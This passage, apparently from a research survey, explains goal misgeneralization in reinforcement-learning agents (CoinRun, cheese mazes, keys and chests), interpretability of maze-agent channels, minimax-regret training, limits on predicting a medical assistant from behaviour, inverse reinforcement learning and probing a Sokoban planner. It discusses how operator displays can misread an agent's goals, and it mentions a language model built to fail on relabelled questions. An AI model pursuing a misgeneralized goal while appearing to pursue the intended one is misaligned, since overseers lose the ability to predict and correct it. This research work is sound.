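| What the movements did | Agent penalty | Device penalty | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the usual goal square, with the goal there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Went to the usual goal square after the goal had moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 99.99% |
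| Wandered at random, except where they met a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Went to the goal wherever it was | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The comparison correctly classifies going to the old goal square as purposeful and wandering as a loss of competence. It is less useful in a game like CoinRun, because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable and someone has to list the possible goals beforehand. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. This makes it unclear whether the definition covers an agent that picks up the coin 59% of the time, mostly by running into it.

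Language models can fail in a similar way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model deliberately built to do so. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the questions it trained on, but fell from 40% to zero when the same questions had a different label.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

"It wants to reach the end" was not quite right either. The training method used an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and highest when the agent was touching the end wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A display of the outcome with the highest estimate would have read "reach the wall".

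Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, so "move right" was a better description of what this agent did.

The actor doesn't use the critic's estimate when choosing an action, so the estimate fails one of the two conditions for an explicitly represented goal. But it is easy to display and looks like a measure of what the agent wants, so someone trying to read intentions from the network could mistake it for the agent's goal.

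Agents in other games learned different substitutes. In one game, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had. By Ward and colleagues' test, an agent that wanted open chests would intend to collect only the keys it needed, because an extra key wouldn't help.

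### A maze agent that sometimes wants cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed in larger regions around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to go to cheese in other parts of the maze, but the preference for the corner persisted until the region was quite large.

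Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents in detail. In its training mazes, the cheese was in the 5 by 5 block of squares nearest the corner. In new mazes with cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Neither the assumption that it wanted cheese nor the assumption that it wanted the corner predicted its behaviour well.

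These mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and the corner start out the same, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

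They then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

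The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances increased. This is decent evidence that its choice depends on the maze. The regression still predicts the wrong choice in more than one maze in six, so either other factors matter too or the agent is partly unpredictable.

Mini and colleagues argue that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. If the agent cared only about getting the reward quickly, its behavior should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. The regression gives their claim only slight support. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and that distance had little or no effect in several other agents trained with different cheese regions. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters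 much more, since leaving it out lowers the accuracy to 75.9%.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, the network produces 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. They looked at pictures of the channels and found eleven with high values near the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

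To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing the eleven channels' values with those recorded from another maze. If the channels matter because they track the cheese, the swap should have little effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and a larger one when it is in different places. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40% when it was in a different place.

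If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the first number should have been close to zero. The researchers accept that the channels have some weak effect for other reasons.

A broader test, which averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in a maze, gave weaker results. Swapping the channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese in a random place, compared with 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively, for eleven other channels. The channels may still matter a lot at the few squares where the agent has a real choice, since most of a maze has only one sensible way to go.

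Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent by changing a single activation. They set the number at a chosen position in one channel's grid to 5.5, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This is strong evidence that the channel affects the agent's behavior, because nothing else had changed.

But the control was only partial. It worked best for targets near the route to the top right-hand corner, and the agent often ignored targets far from that route. To compare methods, the researchers calculated the typical probability that the agent takes the correct next step towards a target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. It was higher still when they put real cheese at the target, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't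 found.

The eleven channels might represent something closer to a belief about where the cheese is than a goal. In another experiment, the researchers recorded the agent's activations for a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference didn't make it pursue the cheese more. Both results are easier to explain if the researchers had changed what the agent perceived rather than how much it wanted cheese.

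The way the rest of the network uses the information is better evidence of a preference. The agent went to the location indicated by the swapped channels when it was near the corner, but ignored it when it was far away, just as it often ignored real cheese far from the corner. So the network seems to represent where the cheese is and tends to act on that information in some mazes but not others. This supports Mini and colleagues' conclusion that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which it pursues. Fodor might have accepted the channels as inner states that help to cause behaviour, but they represent only a location, not a planned route like those researchers have decoded from other networks.

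### What a display would have shown

Suppose a designer had built a policy graph from recordings of the agent playing the original CoinRun levels, with "collect the coin" as a proposed desire. The agent reliably reached the coin in these levels, so the display would usually have shown a high probability for "intends to collect the coin". The designer might never have thought to add "intends to reach the end", which would have had almost the same probability. If both had been included, the designer would have had no reason to remove either.

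If someone moved the coin, the display's output would depend on the predicates. If they covered only the obstacles and the distance to the end, states in the altered levels would match states in the recordings, and the display would keep showing "intends to collect the coin" while the agent ran past it. If the predicates also covered the coin's position, the agent would soon reach states that never occurred in the recordings, and the display could indicate that it had no record of them.

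An operator who thinks the agent intends to collect the coin might take a while to notice the mistake. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, predicting that the agent would collect the coin would have been right in 59% of the altered levels. The operator could conclude that the agent wants coins but often fails to get them, when it really just bumps into them often. Comparing the 59% with the crude program's 55.50% makes the mistake much easier to see.

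For the maze agent, "going to the cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time in the altered mazes where the agent had to choose. A display that used the three distances could have done better, but only after somebody had watched the agent in thousands of altered mazes. A display that used the eleven channels could have marked the cheese's position correctly and still been wrong about where the agent was going.

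### Training on levels that separate the goals

Instead of improving the display, designers can try to train the agent to pursue the intended goal in new situations. Adding levels where the coin is not at the end works well if the designers have thought to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that looks for such levels automatically.

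They first explain why a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns an average of 0.99, while a perfect mouse earns 1. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it may produce the corner-seeking mouse. That mouse would earn almost nothing in mazes where the cheese is usually somewhere else.

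Their solution uses regret, which is how much less a policy earns in a level than the best possible policy would. If V(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in level θ, the regret is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Regret is the gap between the best possible result on a level and the result the mouse gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when the cheese is somewhere else. In minimax-regret training, a second program chooses levels to maximize the mouse's regret, while the mouse learns to minimize it. The second program will choose levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. It needs no information about corners, because it selects levels only by regret.

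Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within 0.01 of the best result on this objective, the mouse will earn within 0.01 of the best possible reward in any new mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the second program can choose any of those levels and that the reward is correct in all of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover situations the designer can't simulate.

They compared ordinary training with several practical versions of the method in three simple games, with separating levels making up 0% to 10% of the levels supplied. In the game with cheese in a corner, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until the share of separating levels reached about 10%, but every version of the new method worked at 1%, and some worked below that. In a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish, ordinary training was good enough at 1%. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. These differences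 suggest that designers can't rely on a standard share of separating levels.

The practical versions fall short of the proof in two ways. If separating levels are extremely rare or missing, a program that picks from the levels it has seen may never find one. Making small random edits to levels can solve this, but only if the edits can separate the goals, for instance by moving the cheese. The program also has to estimate the regret without knowing the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest reward the agent had earned in that level in its place. This worked badly in their version of keys and chests. An agent rarely does well there by luck, so the estimates were too low in the levels that mattered, and one version of the method did worse than ordinary training. It did much better when the researchers calculated the best possible reward directly.

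*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a better way to estimate regret. Combined with a new way of generating levels, it consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. This approach may well help with problems like keys and chests, but a direct test on agents with competing goals would be more convincing.

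Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person which goal the agent should pursue instead. Their agent explored 50 altered CoinRun levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between pictures representing the two goals. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the altered levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without asking. This is an appealing use of an operator display, because the operator chooses between goals that the recordings could not distinguish. But the company that developed the method keeps the algorithm private, and the experiment covered only one game with an obvious pair of goals.

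### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

There are mathematical limits on what an agent's past behaviour can show about how it will act in new situations, but knowing how it was trained can help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects in mazes. An agent might learn to reach a red cross, or a blue diamond and then a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

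The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's usual choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this consistency, because no agent had ever had to choose between two rewarding objects.

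They also predicted the choices from the training history alone. In their model, an object's score is the sum of scores for its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises its score, and more of the increase goes to features that the network learns easily. For an agent trained only on red crosses, the fitted model gives a blue cross a score of about 0.57 and a red ring about −1.34. The predicted probability that the agent prefers the blue cross to the red ring is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−1.91) ≈ 0.87.

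The model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young considered only runs that ended at one of the two objects. These figures are for the agents used to fit the model, but on a related measure the model did almost as well for agents left out of the fitting. A version given information about only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 77.28% and 71.69%. Earlier goals continued to affect agents' preferences. For example, the agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

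These particular preferences may not carry over to other agents. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, so a designer would need to fit the model again for a different agent. The designer could then use it to choose which rival goals to add to a display's list, such as "reach any cross" alongside "reach the red cross".

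## A medical assistant moved to different patients

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. An agent with the right goal can still surprise people, because its choices also depend on how it thinks the world works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can predict an agent in a new situation from its past behaviour. The observer knows the agent's goal, can assume that it picks whatever it thinks is best, and has unlimited data on how its choices turned out. Even so, the observer may be unable to predict which of two treatments the agent will choose.

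Bellot and colleagues take their idea of belief from Dennett. They treat an agent's beliefs as whatever follows from a world model that accounts for its behaviour. They don't claim that the agent stores this model anywhere.

### Models of cause and effect

The world models in the paper are structural causal models. Such a model has a list of variables and, for each one, a rule that sets its value from other variables and hidden factors. The rules and the probabilities of the hidden factors together determine how often each combination of values occurs.

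The rules also let us work out what happens when someone interferes. Suppose one rule sets a barometer's reading from the air pressure, and another sets the weather the same way. If someone holds the needle at "storm", we replace the barometer's rule with the fixed value "storm" and leave the other rule alone, so the weather doesn't change. We couldn't learn this from a table of how often each reading goes with each kind of weather, because "storm" readings and storms usually occur together.

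An agent is "grounded" in its training environment if it is right about how often each outcome follows each of its decisions there. Bellot and colleagues assume the agent is grounded, which is reasonable if it has had a lot of practice there. But a grounded agent can still have the wrong rules for what produces those frequencies.

### Two models behind one record

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and the assistant's goal is to maximize the average outcome. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the disease. Patients come in five equally likely types that differ in things like fitness, and nobody can observe a patient's type.

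| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for three out of five patient types and treatment 0 works for two, so an assistant that has to give every patient the same treatment will choose treatment 1.

Now a hospital wants to use the assistant for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Among earlier patients whose blood pressure was 1, treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped half. These results are not enough to predict the assistant's choice, because patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never had a blood pressure of 1 in training, and the assistant could believe anything about how they would respond.

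Bellot and colleagues give two models, A and B, that both produce the table above. In model A, treatment 1 helps everyone except type 2 when blood pressure is 1, and helps only types 2 and 4 when it is 0. In model B, treatment 1 helps types 1 and 4 when blood pressure is 1, and types 1 and 2 when it is 0. The models differ on a type 3 patient with a blood pressure of 1, for example, but there was no such patient in training. The next table shows the outcomes when the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1.

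| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An assistant that had learned model A would choose treatment 1, and one that had learned model B would choose treatment 0. Both would have the same goal, and both would have learned every frequency in the training data correctly. More training records of the same kind wouldn't help an observer tell them apart. A display reading "intends to make the patient well" would be correct for both assistants, but the operator wouldn't know which treatment to expect.

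### The range of possible preferences

The "preference gap" is how much higher the assistant rates one treatment than the other. The assistant chooses treatment 1 if the gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0, with blood pressure fixed at 1, is positive.

To find the possible values, we can split the patients into two groups. In training, 40% already had a blood pressure of 1, so the drug changes nothing for them, as long as it has no other effects. A grounded assistant knows how they respond. Treatment 1 works for all of them, which contributes 0.4 to its average, and treatment 0 works for half, which contributes 0.2. The assistant could believe that either treatment works for all of the other 60%, or for none. The averages it expects must therefore lie in these ranges:

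treatment 0: from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

treatment 1: from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

The lowest possible gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and for treatment 0 over treatment 1 it is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. These are the two bounds in the paper. With no data, both would be −1, so the record provides some information, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

Model B has a gap of exactly −0.4, so nobody could improve on that bound without making further assumptions.

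The gap for treatment 1 can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. These bounds cover every model that fits the record but give no probability for each one, which Bellot and colleagues mention as a possible limitation. So although two thirds of the range is positive, we can't conclude that there is a two-thirds chance that the assistant will choose treatment 1.

### When an observer can rule out a choice

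Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it wouldn't be the best choice under any model that fits the record. The agent is strongly predictable if only one decision is left. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two treatments, but with twenty, a hospital might be satisfied if it could rule out the one dangerous drug.

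The observer can rule out a decision if some alternative is better even when we compare the alternative's worst case with the decision's best case. Suppose a share p of training patients had a blood pressure of 1, and treatments 1 and 0 worked for shares s₁ and s₀ of them. The observer can then rule out treatment 0 if

p s₁ > p s₀ + (1 − p).

This is a special case of the paper's first theorem, which also allows for other information about the patient. Bellot and colleagues prove that when the condition fails for every alternative, the decision can't be ruled out, because some model that fits the record makes that decision the better choice.

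In the example, s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0.5, so p would have to be more than two thirds for the observer to predict treatment 1 with certainty, but p is 0.4. If p were 0.8, treatment 1 would be worth at least 0.8 and treatment 0 at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer could make that prediction.

Since s₁ can't be more than 1 and s₀ can't be less than 0, p has to be more than one half. In this simple setting, an observer can't rule out anything about a condition that came up in fewer than half of the training cases. That requirement is very demanding because operators mostly worry about rare conditions.

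Training in several environments helps because each one limits what the agent can believe, and the observer can use the tightest limits. Suppose a hospital will hold patients' blood pressure and diet at chosen values, and only 30% of ordinary training patients had both values. The assistant could then believe anything about the other 70%. But if it had also trained in a clinic where everyone followed the chosen diet and 80% had the chosen blood pressure, the observer would have to guess about only 20%.

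If the assistant knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and nobody knows what, the observer can't rule anything out, and the bounds go back to −1 whatever the record contains. The change could, for example, reverse everyone's blood pressure, which would put every type of patient in a state that the assistant had never seen that type in. The drug was easier to handle because it left types 1 and 4 as they were.

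In an intermediate case, the new patients are older, and the observer and the assistant both know that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, but not why. For patients with that blood pressure, the bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is about −0.55, and the bound for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is still −1. The true limits may be narrower, because Bellot and colleagues haven't proved that these bounds are the tightest possible.

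A hospital might also want to know whether the assistant regards its own decisions as fair. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the assistant expects that the outcome would be the same if the patient had belonged to a different group, such as another sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that for any behaviour, the difference the assistant expects between the two outcomes could be zero, and the possible values always span a range of width 1. So behaviour can never show that an agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.

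### Weaker and stronger assumptions

So far we have assumed that the assistant pursues exactly the outcome that the observer measures. It might instead have learned to pursue something that usually accompanies that outcome. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bounds are −1 again.

Suppose, however, that the measured outcome is a biomarker, and that the assistant has its own idea of health but regards at least 90% of patients with a good marker as healthy. It must then value treatment 1 at no less than 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. But it might regard everyone who gets treatment 0 as healthy, whatever their marker, so treatment 0 could be worth 1. The bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, and the other bound is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Even if the 90% were 100%, the first bound would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the assumption covers only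 patients with a good marker.

The assistant might also be slightly wrong about the training frequencies. If each of its probabilities could be off by up to 0.1, the bounds fall to −0.6 and −0.9. Bellot and colleagues report −0.55 and −0.88, but they estimated these values by trying random sets of beliefs, which can miss the worst case.

Observers can get narrower ranges by assuming more. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome, then the outcomes of earlier patients with a blood pressure of 1 can be used to predict outcomes for patients on the drug. The assistant would expect averages of 1 and 0.5 and would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues make a milder assumption, that there is no such hidden factor among patients who are alike in some measured respect, and show that it still gives tighter bounds. These assumptions are useful only if the assistant's own model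 satisfies them. In models A and B the patient's type affects both blood pressure and the outcome, so an observer who assumed otherwise would confidently predict treatment 1 and be wrong about an assistant that had learned model B.

The bounds may be too pessimistic, because they count every model that fits, however contrived, and a neural network may be much more likely to learn some models than others. An observer who knew those probabilities could make much better predictions, but somebody has to find out what they are. One option is to prefer simpler explanations, but researchers have found a serious problem with this when the unknown is an agent's goal.

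### Uncertain beliefs and uncertain goals

The observer knew the medical assistant's goal but was uncertain about its beliefs. Most earlier research deals with the opposite case. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers usually assume that an agent understands its environment and try to work out which rewards it is pursuing.

The problem is harder when the agent's rewards and beliefs are both unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine an agent's rewards, its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. If researchers can take the rewards as known, they can sometimes recover the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis players, researchers assumed that a server only wants to win the game. They also made some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, and could then infer how players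 thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Without the assumption about winning, the researchers couldn't tell whether a player who rarely serves wide thinks wide serves are risky or just dislikes them.

Some methods estimate an agent's rewards and its assumptions about how the task works at the same time. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) does this by comparing the agent's behaviour with that of a family of trained agents that differ in both. The method recovered both correctly for a simulated agent, but its accuracy for a real agent would depend on whether any member of the family resembles that agent.

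Even when an agent's beliefs are known, its goal may not be. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a policy π that is optimal in one known environment. Let R be the list of rewards for each state, γ the discount on later rewards, and P_π and P_a the tables of where the policy and a single action a lead from each state. The rewards fit if, for every action a,

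(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. In words, following the policy must be at least as good as taking any other action once and then following the policy.

Usually many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, since an agent that doesn't care what happens has no reason to act differently. Ng and Russell suggest choosing rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that the agent has those rewards.

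### Changing the maze

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer can infer an agent's rewards much better by choosing the environments the agent acts in. Some of the ambiguity about rewards is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what an agent does in any environment. They set this ambiguity aside and study the kind that better experiments could remove.

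In one of their mazes, an agent always takes a shortest route to square x. It might value only x, or it might also value square y a little and pass through y when a shortest route goes that way. Both explanations fit everything it does in that maze. By moving the walls, an observer can find out that y matters to the agent, and how much. In one altered maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 would mean that y is worth more than 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x.

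An observer who can change the environment in any way needs very few experiments. The observer first finds the best state by having the agent choose between many pairs of states in each experiment, which halves the list of candidates. The observer can find the worst state in the same way. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the observer adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 20 experiments.

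Because real observers can't make a mouse jump from one corner of a maze to another, Amin and Singh also tested a version in which the observer could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. The largest reward was 10, and with only one maze, even the best method they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They prove that choosing each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible is close to the best strategy.

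*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the idea by studying how to choose a sequence of environments when the observer can't ask an expert what it would do in a particular state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can also resolve the ambiguity for agents that randomise their actions in a certain way, by seeing them act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors.

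These are good results for an agent that knows each new environment and acts optimally in it, but a neural agent may do neither. The maze agent that sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner didn't act as if it had one fixed set of rewards, so an observer who used Amin and Singh's method on it could get contradictory answers.

### A mouse that hates cheese

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents that may be irrational. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits the behaviour π.

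A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want cheese and plan well, may hate cheese and always act against that preference, or may want nothing and go to the cheese by reflex. All three descriptions predict the same moves in every maze, so Amin and Singh's solution of building new mazes doesn't help tell them apart.

Simplicity alone does not pick out the right description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function will also produce the behaviour if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The reflex description is about that simple, because its planner repeats the behaviour and its reward is always zero. The mouse that hates cheese is about as simple as the mouse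 that wants it, since a couple of minus signs turn one description into the other.

They also argue that the description a sensible observer would give of a person is much more complicated than the reflex one, because it has to specify exactly how strong every bias is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, and the problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on it. That problem does depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the preferred description is very short.

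People often agree about one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. Dennett makes one such assumption when he starts by treating an agent as rational and then revises downwards. This assumption may be easier to justify for a neural agent than for a person, because engineers know what the agent's training rewarded. If training rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese, they have some reason to think it wants cheese, but that reason comes from the training program, not from watching the mouse.

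An observer's assumptions about an agent's rationality can also be slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly how far an agent can depart from the standard assumptions before an observer who relies on them infers the wrong rewards.

### Recovering a world model from choices

If an agent's goals are hard to infer, it may be easier to give it goals and infer its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take a goal as an input, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report it". The researchers prove that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals with many steps, anyone who can set its goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment responds to actions, without looking inside the agent.

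Suppose a robot pushes on a stiff door that opens 30% of the time, and we want to learn that rate by watching the robot. We tell it to push 10 times, and its first action commits it to one of two targets: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance of success, so a competent robot chooses that. When r is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so it switches. We can infer from the switch at 3 out of 10 that the door opens about 30% of the time.

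Real agents make mistakes. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, and let n be the largest number of steps in its goals. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P is 0.5, an optimal agent gives an error of at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps. An agent that may succeed only half as often gives the same accuracy with goals of 101 steps. So we can infer a lot about what an agent has learned from its ability to pursue long goals, even if it often fails.

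Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agent became better at longer goals. They also proved that the method can't work for an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can do as well as possible without having learned the probabilities.

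*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state of their environment, provided δ is less than one half. Oddly, such an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to the environment's true state.

These theorems show that a capable agent's choices contain enough information to build a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from the agent's own view of it. To recover the agent's view, Richens and colleagues have to assume that its choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model. The method also starts from goals that people give the agent, so it can't reveal the goal of an agent like the CoinRun one, which never received a goal as an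 input.

The method wouldn't settle the medical example either. It recovers how often each result follows each action, which is the same in models A and B. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can learn to pursue new goals without learning which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but needs that knowledge to adapt when someone changes one of them. An observer could therefore recover a perfect world model from the medical assistant's choices and still not know which treatment it would give to patients on the drug.

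## A puzzle-solving network whose plan was read from its activations

An observer who can only watch an agent has to guess the beliefs behind its choices, and in the medical example two equally good guesses led to opposite treatments. Researchers with access to the agent's network can also record its activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used activations to draw the routes along which an agent would push boxes, before it pushed them.

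The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game. In this version, the player moves around an 8 by 8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. This is why researchers often use Sokoban to study planning.

Some Sokoban agents plan because their designers built them to. MuZero, for example, learns a world model and uses a search algorithm to try out moves in it. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has neither. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the layers update these numbers three times, mostly using the numbers for neighbouring squares. Each update is called a tick. Training rewarded the agent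 for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and penalised it slightly for every step. After 250 million training moves, it solved 97.3% of levels it hadn't seen before.

Agents of this type solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also do better with more computation, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agents plan.

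### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's activations to predict something from them. For each possible answer k, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k the list of weights for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. Fitting the weights changes nothing in the network.

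Even if the activations recorded only where the boxes and walls are, a large, flexible probe could learn to solve the puzzle from them. Its success would then show nothing about whether the agent had a plan. A linear probe is safer because a weighted sum can't do much puzzle-solving. Bush and colleagues' smallest probes had 160 weights, 32 for each of five answers. As a further check, they trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the activations. If it had done equally well, there would have been no reason to think that the network had worked anything out.

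They also had to decide what to look for. They guessed that a network laid out like the board would plan square by square, and they chose two concepts:

- whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so
- whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, in which direction the next push will go

The possible answers for each are up, down, left, right and never. Nobody knows the correct answers until the level is over, so the researchers ran the agent through 3,000 levels to train the probes and another 1,000 to test them.

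For most squares the correct answer is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time and be useless. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each answer separately, using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

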